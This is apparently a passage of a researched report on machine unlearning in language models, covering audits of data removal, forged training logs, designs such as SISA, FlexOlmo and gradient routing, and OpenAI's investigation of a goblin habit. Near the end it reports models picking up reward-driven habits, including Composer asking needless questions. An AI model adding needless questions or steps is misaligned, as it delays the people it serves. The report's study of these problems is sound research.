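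A company that keeps its model's weights private can prevent much of the leakage. It decides who may fine-tune the model, can test each compressed version before release, and controls how the model samples its answers. On the TOFU benchmark, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage barely rose with the number of attempts when the model could choose only among its most likely tokens. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can change the sampling, compress the model or train it further, so suppression offers much less protection.

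Even thorough removal of data from a model's weights doesn't delete the copies an assistant keeps elsewhere. Xu and colleagues point out that stored memories, search indexes and caches can bring the information back after a model update. If the assistant's notes still include the customer's medical details, it can repeat them no matter how well the company has edited the model.

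## How can anyone check that data has been removed?

No test of a finished model can prove that a particular record has left no trace in it. A test can show that a removal failed, and passing several good tests makes success more plausible, but checking how the provider produced the model gives stronger evidence. The checks a person can run therefore depend on their access. The customer who wants the May conversation removed sees only the assistant's answers, while the company has the weights, the training data and the logs.

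### Membership inference and the AUC score

Membership inference is a way to guess from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. Many versions use the model's loss on the record, because models usually predict text better after training on it. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so a good test adjusts for that. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, divide a record's loss under the tested model by its loss under the base model, the version before fine-tuning. A ratio of 0.7 means fine-tuning cut the loss by 30%, so the model probably trained on that record or something similar.

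To check a removal, an evaluator compares the ratios of the deleted records with those of records the model never trained on. The usual summary is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random deleted record has a higher ratio than a random unseen one. Suppose three deleted records have ratios of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and three unseen records have 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1. The deleted record has the higher ratio in only one of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 1/9, or 0.11. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratios separate the groups no better than chance, and a value near 0 shows as clear a separation as a value near 1.

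An AUC near 0.5, which evaluators often read as a sign that the model has forgotten the records, may instead mean that the test is too weak to detect membership. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) cites evidence that membership inference performs poorly on large language models, in some cases hardly better than chance. If a test already gave 0.5 before the removal, a result of 0.5 afterwards is not evidence of forgetting. The evaluator may also have chosen the wrong comparison records, the problem Gulati and Wunder studied.

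### Trying the test on a retrained model

Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 records from either ArxivMIA (abstracts of research papers) or BookMIA (text from books). They then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of the records. A sound test should give these retrained models an AUC near 0.5 on the 200 missing records, and the researchers accepted anything from 0.45 to 0.55.

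The retrained Llama and Qwen models scored 0.474 and 0.473 on ArxivMIA, but 0.122 and 0.257 on BookMIA. An evaluator relying on BookMIA would have concluded that a model had failed to forget records that were never in its fine-tuning data.

The choice of comparison group seems to have caused the problem. BookMIA sorts books by whether a language model probably saw them in pre-training. The deleted records came from the "probably seen" group and the comparison records came from the other, so the test partly measured the difference between two sets of books. Fine-tuning on the 800 remaining records probably also made similar text easier to predict, including the deleted records. When the researchers instead compared the deleted records with records from the same group that had been kept out of fine-tuning, the score for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They added this check after seeing the problem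 and did not run it on Llama, so it supports the explanation in only one of the two failed settings.

The base models scored about 0.46 on both collections, so testing them would not have revealed the mismatch. In the customer's case, a fair comparison would use conversations that the company had kept out of training, from the same period and on similar subjects.

### Four conditions for a successful removal

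Once a comparison group has passed this check, Gulati and Wunder judge an edited model on four conditions:

1. **Membership.** The AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. **Targeted change.** The loss on the deleted records moves at least half as far as retraining would have moved it. The loss on retained records moves by no more than 20% of that same distance, up or down.
3. **Usefulness.** Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, rises by no more than 10% on retained records and on separate test records.
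4. **A valid run.** The loss never becomes infinite or undefined, and never exceeds 20 on any batch.

Suppose the loss on the deleted records is 2.0 before removal and would be 2.4 after retraining without them. An edited model with a loss of 2.3 on those records has achieved 75% of the 0.4 increase. If its loss on retained records has risen from 2.0 to 2.05, that rise is 12.5% of the 0.4 increase and raises perplexity by about 5%, so the model passes both tests.

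A method passes only if each of its three runs, which use different random choices, produces a checkpoint that meets all four conditions. On ArxivMIA with Llama, where the comparison was valid, retraining passed every time. No tested configuration of the three editing methods passed. These methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each combined with training on retained records, and SCRUB, which trains a copy to match the original model on retained records and differ from it on deleted ones.

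Four of the seven strengths of gradient ascent in one series would have passed on the membership condition alone, because they brought the average AUC into the accepted range. But they also multiplied perplexity on retained records by between 13 and 49 million. The removal had wrecked these models, which is why they no longer distinguished deleted records from unseen ones. Averages across runs can also mislead. Another setting met the targeted-change and usefulness conditions on average, but only one of its three models met both, and none met the membership condition.

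Ordinary updates can also resemble removal. Training the ArxivMIA model on 200 new records, without deleting any, moved the loss on the supposedly deleted records by 13% of the retraining distance. A company that updates its assistant every month can't treat the whole difference between its June and July versions as evidence of removal. To isolate the effect of the removal, it would have to save checkpoints immediately before and after it.

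These results cover only small models, adapters and fine-tuning data. The evaluator must know which records went into training and be able to retrain without some of them, which is rarely possible for pre-training. The thresholds are practical choices that the researchers fixed before their main runs. Other settings of the three methods might pass, and a stronger membership test might still find traces in a model that meets all four conditions.

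### When deleted records are rare

A high AUC also says little about how far to trust a verdict on one record. Suppose someone scans a large collection to find the records that a provider has deleted. If the deleted share is π, the test catches a fraction t of deleted records and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, the share of flags that are right is:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If there is one deleted record for every 100 others, π is 1/101. For every 101 records, a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate flags an average of 0.9 deleted records and 10 others, so only 0.9/10.9, or about 8%, of its flags are right. If the two groups were the same size, 90% would be right. With one deleted record per 100 others and the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half the flags to be right.

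Gulati and Wunder found the same effect with much better detectors, which compared the model before and after retraining. These detectors had an AUC of at least 0.993, but the researchers project that only 37% to 79% of flags would be correct with one deleted record for every 100 others. This projection assumes that the hit and false-alarm rates stay as measured.

The customer with one conversation has a related problem, because an AUC needs groups of records. An auditor could check only whether the May conversation's score falls within the range of scores for similar unseen conversations. Many records that did influence the model would also fall within that range.

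### Evidence of deletion can reveal who asked for it

A provider may also want to show a customer that it acted on a request to remove data. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) calls this auditability and adds it to three criteria that are more common: forgetting, usefulness on retained data, and resistance to leakage.

To measure auditability, the provider compares the original model with the edited one. For each word piece in an answer, it takes the logarithm of the original model's probability minus the logarithm of the edited model's, then averages these differences to get the gap. If editing cuts every probability from 50% to 5%, the gap is ln(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3, while a cut from 50% to 45% gives a gap of about 0.1. The audit score is the AUC for telling requested records from retained ones by their gaps, and here a value near 1 is good.

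The leakage test uses only the edited model's answers, which are all an outsider would see. It checks whether refusals and repetitive text are more common for deleted authors than for invented authors who were never in the data.

Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven methods on TOFU with a model of about 3 billion weights, and none met all four criteria. The table shows six of the methods. DPO trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know".

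| Method | Forgetting | Usefulness | Resistance to leakage | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | No | Partly | No |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| NPO | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| RMU | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| UNDIAL | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A method's weak point can change with the size of the model. One of the other five, PDU, scored 0.579 for usefulness and 1.000 for resistance to leakage on this model. On a model with 8 billion weights, it scored 0.901 for usefulness and 0.426 for resistance to leakage. A provider would therefore need to repeat the tests on its own model.

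Making data removal easier to audit also makes it harder to prevent leaks. To give providers evidence of removal, the edited model must behave differently on the data they asked to have removed. If outsiders can see the difference, they can infer that the data was once in the model and that someone asked for its removal. In one example, a model edited with gradient ascent and a retain loss answered a question about a deleted author by repeating the word "Literature" 200 times. An assistant that did this only for one customer's name would reveal the removal request to anyone who typed the name. People who can query both the old and new versions may be able to reconstruct deleted text from the differences.

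### A remedy that trains on the audit score

Tiwary and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The first stage, GapWiden, trains an edited model to have an average gap of at least 6 on the requested data and close to 0 on retained data. A gap of 6 makes each word piece about 400 times less likely on average. The second stage, GapVeil, hides this difference from users. The original model drafts an answer, and the system calculates the draft's gap. If the gap is too large, the system bans the draft's content words and has the original model try again, up to three times. If every draft fails, users get the one with the smallest gap.

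On the 8-billion-weight model, the average scores improved on all four criteria. But GapWiden trains the model on the same kind of score that the provider then presents as evidence. A perfect audit score shows that the two models assign different probabilities to the requested answers, which a provider can achieve without removing the underlying knowledge. The researchers calculated four versions of the audit score for each method and reported the best, which favours high scores.

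The larger problem is that GapVeil only filters the answers of the original model, which still contains everything it learned from the deleted data. The provider has to keep the old weights for as long as the system runs, and anyone who obtained them would have a model fully influenced by that data. Tiwary and colleagues assume that both sets of weights stay secret and warn against using their method on models with published weights.

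The filter can also replace true statements with false ones. In the TOFU data, the invented author Hina Ameen teaches at the University of Karachi. With one editing method, the filtered system said she had no ties to any educational institution. A retrained model might guess wrongly too, but a real person who asked for deletion may not want an assistant to invent details about them. On the MUSE news articles, the average score on retained material fell from 0.569 to 0.380. The deleted and retained articles share many names and phrases, so the filter also blocked correct answers about the retained ones.

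The experiments show that the two goals conflict directly. For gradient ascent, GapWiden alone raised an outsider's advantage (the distance of the leakage AUC from 0.5) from 0.10 to 0.30. GapVeil brought it back down, to between 0.11 and 0.15 for all eleven methods.

### Audits of internal representations

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed with image classifiers that a provider can pass checks on a model's answers without changing what happens inside the model. Some auditors therefore also examine the model's activations.

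Goel and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a language model's activations whether a text belonged to the forget set. They estimated how much of this information was present in both the original and the edited model, and called it residual knowledge. The label is yes or no, so it carries at most 1 bit. On TOFU with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits, NPO 0.26 and RMU 0.08. A model retrained without the data had 0.002 bits, which suggests the measure responds to the data's influence.

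Output tests can rank the methods differently from measures of residual knowledge. On a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, NPO scored better than RMU on forget quality (0.73 against 0.56) but left about three times as much residual knowledge. Residual knowledge also predicted how easily attackers could bring back the removed data. For attacks that fine-tuned the Llama model, the correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a strong membership test.

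The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is good evidence that removal failed, but a low value is only weak evidence that it worked. RMU scored lowest for residual knowledge among the five editing methods tested, yet earlier work found that training on as few as ten unrelated examples could undo its effect. A simple probe may miss knowledge that further training can recover.

Zhou and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether the provider carried out the requested removal at all. Their audit runs the original and edited models on the same images and measures four kinds of change:

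- which activations are strongest
- the overall direction of the activations
- which other images have the most similar activations
- how closely an image resembles others of its kind

It compares the changes for deleted images with those for similar retained images and accepts the removal if at least two of the four differences are larger than chance would explain.

Across six removal methods, the audit correctly accepted an average of 98.9% of removals of a whole class, such as all photos of one person, and 94.9% of removals of individual images. In a test that included deceptive submissions, accuracy for individual images fell from 95.7% to 77.4% without the comparison with retained images.

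But the audit also accepted incomplete removal. When the researchers removed only three-quarters of the requested images before retraining a model, the model still passed 84% of the time for whole classes and 65% for individual images. Accepting an approximate method also counts as correct if the provider really ran it, even though such methods can leave information behind. So far, Zhou and colleagues have tested the audit only on image classifiers.

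### Proof by procedure

These audits all infer a model's history from its present state. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this cannot prove what the history was, because different data can produce the same weights. In the one-weight model, for example, a company that trained on the record pairing 2 with 6 could claim to have used one pairing 4 with 6 instead, because both move the weight to 1.8.

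Thudi and colleagues point out that a provider can fake a removal by forging its training log. The log lists saved checkpoints and the batch of data that led from each to the next, so a verifier can repeat the steps and compare the results. The provider already has the genuine log, and only has to replace the batches containing the deleted record with others that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. The researchers found such substitutes for standard models and datasets. They conclude that a provider can prove only that it ran a particular procedure designed for outside inspection.

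Later work makes forged logs look less threatening in practice. Verifiers have to tolerate small differences, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these differences and found that existing forgeries produced errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger, which a careful verifier would notice. The substitute in the one-weight example is easy to find because it has to match only one number, but a substitute batch for a large model has to match billions. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding exact substitutes among valid records may be computationally infeasible even for simple models, but they have not proved it.

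The final weights are still not sufficient evidence on their own, because the verifier also needs the log. For a model as large as K2-Horizon's, 1,000 checkpoints of 758 gigabytes each would take up 758 terabytes. Checking only a sample of steps takes less computation but could easily miss a forgery. If a record appeared in six of 10,000 training steps, a random check of 100 steps would have only about a 6% chance of including any of those six.

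A provider can also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove that it performed a stated calculation without revealing the data or weights involved. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to data removal and includes defences against substitute batches.

A proof that the provider ran a procedure is useful only if the procedure works. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test this by running it many times:

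1. The auditor divides some candidate data into batches and randomly chooses half of them.
2. It trains a model on the chosen batches and the retained data, then applies the removal method to the chosen batches.
3. It uses the edited model to guess which batches were chosen, and may skip those it is unsure about.
4. After repeating this with new random choices, it calculates how often its guesses were right.

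If the removal works, the final model reveals almost nothing about the choice, and about half the guesses are right. A higher success rate sets a minimum for ε, the number that limits how far edited and retrained models may differ under certified removal. In tests on images and Shakespeare's text, the minimum was very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee, which is consistent with that guarantee, but often exceeded 50 or 60 for methods without one. At ε = 50, some outcomes could be e<sup>50</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, times more likely with one procedure than with the other. The audit can show that a guarantee is false, but a small minimum does not prove that the guarantee holds.

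*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that a model can still infer confidential information from other data after exact removal, so even a sound and verified procedure may not satisfy the customer. If the assistant mentions the customer's illness again, the customer can't tell whether the removal failed or the model inferred the illness from other data.

### What users, auditors and providers can see

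Gulati and Wunder distinguish three levels of access to a model: its outputs alone, the checkpoints from before and after the removal, and the weights and gradients. The table adds the customer's view and the ability to rerun training.

| Who is checking | What they can see | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Answers, and any stored notes the product displays | Whether the details still appear |
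| Auditor with outputs only | Answers and their probabilities | Whether deleted records look different from similar unseen ones |
| Auditor with both checkpoints | The same for the models before and after removal | Whether the model changed mainly on the deleted records |
| Auditor with internal access | Activations, weights and gradients | Whether traces remain that the answers do not show |
| Auditor who can rerun training | The training and removal procedures | Whether the removal method breaks its claimed guarantee |
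| Provider | All of this, plus the original data and logs | How the edited model compares with a retrained reference, if it can afford one |

The customer is least able to check that data has been removed, because a refusal may come from a filter, and even a long run of wrong answers does not prove that the weights have changed.

Access to the checkpoints from before and after removal makes checking much more effective and takes little computation. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, comparing the loss before and after removal took 0.067 seconds per record on one graphics processor, and no other detector was consistently better. The auditor must also confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, which Zhou and colleagues assume in their audit.

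These checks also create a privacy risk. To test whether the May conversation is gone, an auditor needs a copy of the conversation and usually the checkpoint trained on it. The company therefore has to keep both until the audit ends, even though the customer has asked it to delete the data.

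## Can systems be built so that what they learn is easier to remove?

Developers can make learned data easier to remove by deciding, before training starts, which parts of a system each record may influence. A later deletion then affects only those parts. This usually lowers accuracy or requires extra storage, and several designs work only if the developer knows in advance what people will want removed. Most of these designs also stop working once the system trains on its own outputs.

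### Splitting the data between separate models

The best-known design is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into parts called shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. A separate model trains on each shard and exchanges no information with the others.
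3. To classify something new, the models vote.
4. To delete a record, the developer takes it out of its shard and retrains that shard's model.

The removal is exact, because the other models never used the record. The developer can save more time by dividing each shard into slices, adding them to training one at a time, and saving a checkpoint before each addition. Retraining then starts from the checkpoint saved just before the deleted record's slice was added. On average, slicing makes retraining a shard at most 1.5 times faster.

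With ten shards, one deletion means retraining on a tenth of the data. If K requests fall at random on S shards, the expected share of shards affected is:

1 − (1 − 1/S)<sup>K</sup>

For twenty requests and ten shards, this is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 0.88, so the developer has to retrain about 8.8 of the ten models on average. Handling the twenty requests one at a time would take even more computation, about as much as two full training runs. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving computation once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

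Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number images 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of image, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and the correct label was among the model's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often.

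Starting every shard's model from one already trained on public images reduced the loss of accuracy. In a test with ten shards and 100 kinds of image, accuracy still fell by about four points. But SISA cannot remove anything the shared starting model learned.

For language models, SISA remains mainly a research method. Lizzo and Heck consider such designs rarely practical at the scale of these models because they need special training pipelines and far more storage. They also cite evidence that splitting the data can make a language model less fair.

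According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee also requires that people choose what to delete without reacting to the model. But a customer may ask for deletion because a deployed assistant repeated their details. The paper extends the guarantee to such requests by drawing each shard independently, so a record can appear in several shards.

### Clustering that tolerates deletions

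*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) presents an early result for unsupervised learning. It describes two versions of k-means, the clustering method from the song example, that delete records exactly, usually without retraining from scratch.

One version, Q-k-means, rounds each cluster's centre to a point on a grid. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 songs has an average tempo of 100.3 beats per minute, which the program rounds to 100. Deleting a song at 150 lowers the average to 100.25, which still rounds to 100, so retraining without that song would produce the same model. The program uses saved records of its calculations to check that the rounded centres would stay the same in every round of training. If any would have changed, or if the deleted song was one of the starting centres, it retrains from scratch.

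The other version, DC-k-means, divides the data at random into groups, clusters each group, and then clusters the resulting centres. Deleting a data point requires rerunning only the clustering of its group and the final step.

Ginart and colleagues tested Q-k-means and DC-k-means on six datasets, with 1,000 deletions from each. On the largest, which had about a million records of network traffic, the average time per deletion fell from 608 seconds with retraining to 1.0 with Q-k-means and 8.6 with DC-k-means. Q-k-means was only 2.2 times faster than retraining on images with 784 values each, because a deletion is more likely to change a rounded value when there are more of them. Cluster quality was usually close to that of ordinary k-means, but on one dataset of cell types the loss was 16% higher with Q-k-means and 44% higher with DC-k-means.

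Rounding works here because the model consists of a few averages over many records. Ginart and colleagues suggest it might also help with neural networks but did not test this.

### A removable module for each data source

Some language models apply the idea behind SISA within a single model by using a mixture of experts. Each layer contains several parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router selects which ones process each token.

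In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) gave each data owner a separate expert. Every owner starts from the same model, trained on public text, and trains a new expert on its own data while the public expert and the shared layers stay frozen. The developer then combines the experts. To withdraw an owner's data, the developer removes that owner's expert and its entry in the router, without further training.

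The combined FlexOlmo model had 37 billion weights and used public text plus seven other collections, such as news, code and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert, the part trained on news, made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks. Keeping the data separate lowered the average score in a smaller test with four collections, where FlexOlmo scored 47.8 and a model trained on all the data together, with twice as much computation, scored 51.5.

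The best version of FlexOlmo also weakens the guarantee slightly, because a final step tunes the router on public text chosen for its similarity to each owner's private data. The private data therefore indirectly influences the whole router, and removing one expert does not undo that influence. Without this step, the model still averaged 51.3.

Removing an expert withdraws a whole collection, so to delete one conversation, the collection's owner would have to retrain the expert on the remaining data. In FlexOlmo, each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public model used. Any copies of the conversation in the public text or in another owner's collection would remain.

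BAR, a successor to FlexOlmo, shows how hard this separation is to keep in later training stages. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. When they froze the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, reinforcement learning on mathematics did not improve the reward. They therefore let each expert's training change its own copy of the shared layers, and averaged the copies afterwards.

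BAR makes experts easy to upgrade. Replacing the code expert raised the code score by 16.5 points and barely changed most other scores. But deleting an expert leaves its contribution in the averaged layers. A developer who had kept all the separate copies could recalculate the average without that expert and retrain the router, which would take much less compute than retraining everything.

Developers can also let the groups of experts form by themselves. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) made all the tokens in a document choose from the same limited pool of experts, which led experts to specialise in subjects such as mathematics. Keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered accuracy on a subject by about one percentage point, compared with ten for an ordinary mixture of experts. Removing experts saves memory but doesn't guarantee that a record's influence is deleted, because no rule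 ties a record to particular experts and all documents train the shared layers.

The Allen Institute for AI, which took part in all three projects, has published the FlexOlmo and EMO models, but they are research releases, and no major commercial assistant is built on them.

### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

A developer can also reserve some weights inside an ordinary model for material that may need to be removed later. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general method for this, which blocks parts of the gradient so that a given record updates only chosen weights.

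Suppose the one-weight model gets a second weight, so that it multiplies its input by a + b, with a = 1 and b = 0. The developer reserves b for removable data. With a learning rate of 0.05, training on a removable record with input 1 and target 9 raises b to 0.8 and leaves a at 1. Setting b back to 0 removes everything the model learned from that record.

The order of training can still cause a leak. If the model next trains on an ordinary record pairing 2 with 6 while b is active, it predicts 3.6, and training raises a to 1.48. Without the removable record, a would have risen to 1.8, so a now carries a trace of that record. The developer can prevent this by switching b off during training on ordinary records.

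In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used both measures in a method called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, reserving some weights for biology, then set those weights to zero. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost, compared with 13 million after RMU, the editing method that scrambles activations. Selective gradient masking took about 6% more computing to reach the same general knowledge.

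The method also tolerates some labelling mistakes. Unlabelled text can update all the weights, but once the reserved weights specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those weights, an effect researchers call absorption.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, which the developer can switch on or off for different customers. The researchers measured a model's knowledge of restricted subjects by how much ordinary training would give the same loss. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM with the relevant modules switched off matched an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering.

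GRAM limits broad abilities but cannot guarantee that a particular record is gone. In the main experiment on real text, restricted data also updated the shared weights about half the time, because this helped the model learn. Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM in production and do not know whether the separation survives later training stages such as reinforcement learning.

Two papers from October 2026 apply gradient routing after pre-training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* moves hazardous knowledge in an existing mixture-of-experts model into removable experts. The method trains only those experts on hazardous text. It then switches them off when training the original experts on general text, so the hazardous knowledge in the original experts fades. But the shared layers stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge already in them remains.

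*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a way to remove behaviour that a flawed reward encourages, such as Composer's needless questions. An adapter learns the unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning, and the developer then removes the adapter. The models had up to 8 billion weights in the reinforcement learning experiments and up to 32 billion in the supervised fine-tuning experiments. For a self-improving system, removing a behaviour may be more useful than removing knowledge of a subject, but the developer still needs a way to recognise the unwanted behaviour during training.

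### Filtering data before training

The simplest way to avoid removing something later is never to train on it. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers of leading models that already filter their pre-training data. A company can also exclude the conversations of users who opt out, or delete names and medical details before training.

At the scale of pre-training, developers have to rely on automatic filters that use little compute. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that misses 2% of hazardous documents, and only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Using it would remove over 8% of the training data, most of it harmless.

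Filtering works well when the labels are good. In tests by Roland and colleagues, larger filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the excluded subjects but kept up on everything else. But filtering took five training runs to serve five groups of customers with different exclusions, while GRAM needed one. Filtering also can't help with a request that arrives after training, such as the customer's July request about the May conversation.

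### Limiting the influence of every record

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a model, whether or not anyone later asks to remove it. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. For every set S of possible models, training must satisfy

P(model trained on D is in S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(model trained on D′ is in S) + δ

Certified removal uses the same formula to compare an edited model with a retrained one. With differential privacy, the guarantee applies from the start.

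The usual training method caps the size of each record's gradient, then adds random noise to the total for the batch. In the one-weight model, the record pairing 2 with 6 has a gradient of −16. With a cap of 1, that record would move w from 1 to 1.05 instead of 1.8, and noise of a similar size would hide even that change. The cap and the noise also make it harder for the model to learn anything rare, so its quality falls.

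Training with differential privacy still makes language models much less useful. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way from the start, and reported that it was about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Google has also used differential privacy in production for the much smaller models that suggest words in its phone keyboard. FlexOlmo's design lets each data owner decide whether to use differential privacy when training their own expert.

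The limit grows with the number of records about the same person. If ε is 0.1 for one conversation, it can reach 2 for a customer with 20 conversations, which allows some outcomes to become up to 7.4 times as likely.

Bourtoule and colleagues stress that limiting the influence of data doesn't eliminate it. Eliminating it would require ε = 0, and then the model could learn nothing from its data. Xu and colleagues note that differential privacy doesn't fulfill a later removal request. It may make the request less urgent, but the company still has to delete the conversation from its files and from future training data.

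### Keeping facts outside the weights

A developer can also keep personal or changeable facts in a searchable store, from which the system retrieves relevant passages when it answers a question. Once someone deletes a passage from the store and its search index, the system can't use it in later answers. Ginart and colleagues call the general principle laziness, because the system doesn't process the data until someone asks a question.

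This design is common in production, and the saved memories in ChatGPT and Copilot are one form of it. But looking something up can't always replace learning it, as C3 AI found with its internal coding system. Deletion also has to reach every copy, including any in memory that several agents share.

### Training on the combined system's outputs

Most of these designs separate the original data, but a self-improvement loop also creates new data that can carry a record's influence from one part of the system to another. Suppose ten SISA models label new messages by majority vote, and all ten then train on the labels. A record in shard 3 might change the third model's vote and turn a 5–5 tie into a 6–4 majority. Deleting the record and retraining that model would leave the label's effects in the other nine. Exact removal would require repeating the vote and all later training.

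Bourtoule and colleagues avoided a milder version of this problem by deciding against training a controller to weight each model's vote, since the controller would also have needed retraining after deletions. Training each model only on labels it had produced itself would keep the models separate in a loop, but it would give up the main benefit of voting, which is that the models can correct one another's mistakes.

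Deletion-efficient clustering has a similar limit. A music service could delete a song from its clusters exactly, but the song may already have changed which recommendations listeners saw and what they played next. If the service has added those plays to its data as new records, deleting the song does not remove them.

In FlexOlmo, an answer can draw on several experts at once. If the developer trains the mathematics expert on answers written with the news expert active, removing the news expert no longer removes all the influence of the news data. The developer could avoid this by generating the answers with only the public and mathematics experts active. With GRAM, the developer could similarly generate shared training data with all restricted modules off. But reinforcement learning may still need to change the shared layers, as it did in BAR.

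Permanently deleting reserved weights can also make later training rounds riskier. If new data contains the restricted subject, the model no longer has a separate place to store it, so training writes it into the remaining weights. Filtering has the same problem, because users' messages and web pages can reintroduce a subject even though a model that never learned it can't pass it to its successor. The developer therefore has to filter the data in every round.

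Differential privacy does better on this test than the other designs. Its guarantee also covers anything later computed from the model, as long as the calculation doesn't use the protected record again. Training a successor on the model's outputs therefore can't increase that record's influence beyond the original limit. If each round uses the record again, the limits add up, so ten rounds at ε = 0.1 can total ε = 1. A new message in which the customer repeats the same details counts as a new record.

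An external store loses its advantage if the company trains on answers that used it, because the facts then pass into the weights. To prevent this, the company could log which passages went into each answer and keep answers based on personal data out of training. If it does train on them, it could at least use the log to identify which later checkpoints a deletion request affects.

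## Can a learned behaviour be traced to the data that caused it?

A developer can sometimes trace a behaviour to the part of training that caused it, but can rarely identify the individual records responsible. One well-documented success involved a harmless habit that OpenAI's models developed in late 2025, when they began to mention goblins far more often than the conversation called for.

### OpenAI's goblins

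OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look alarming at the time.

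The habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and staff found that it was concentrated among certain users. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to use language playfully. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. These shares imply that the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that setting.

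The playful instructions explained part of this, but mentions had also risen from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets audited, compared with the roughly half expected if the words made no difference to the score.

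That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblins also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It describes a feedback loop that can spread such a habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in new outputs.
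4. The developer uses some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

Once a word is in the fine-tuning data, a model can keep using it habitually without the original reward. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

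OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and its output mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4's did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction discourages the words without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction.

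The investigation depended on having a word that a program could count, outputs saved from training, and staff who could see the users' settings, the rewards and the fine-tuning data together. An outsider could have counted uses of "goblin" without being able to trace them to the reward. Many habits can't be detected by counting a word. Cursor, for instance, noticed Composer's needless questions only because it was monitoring how often the model edited code.

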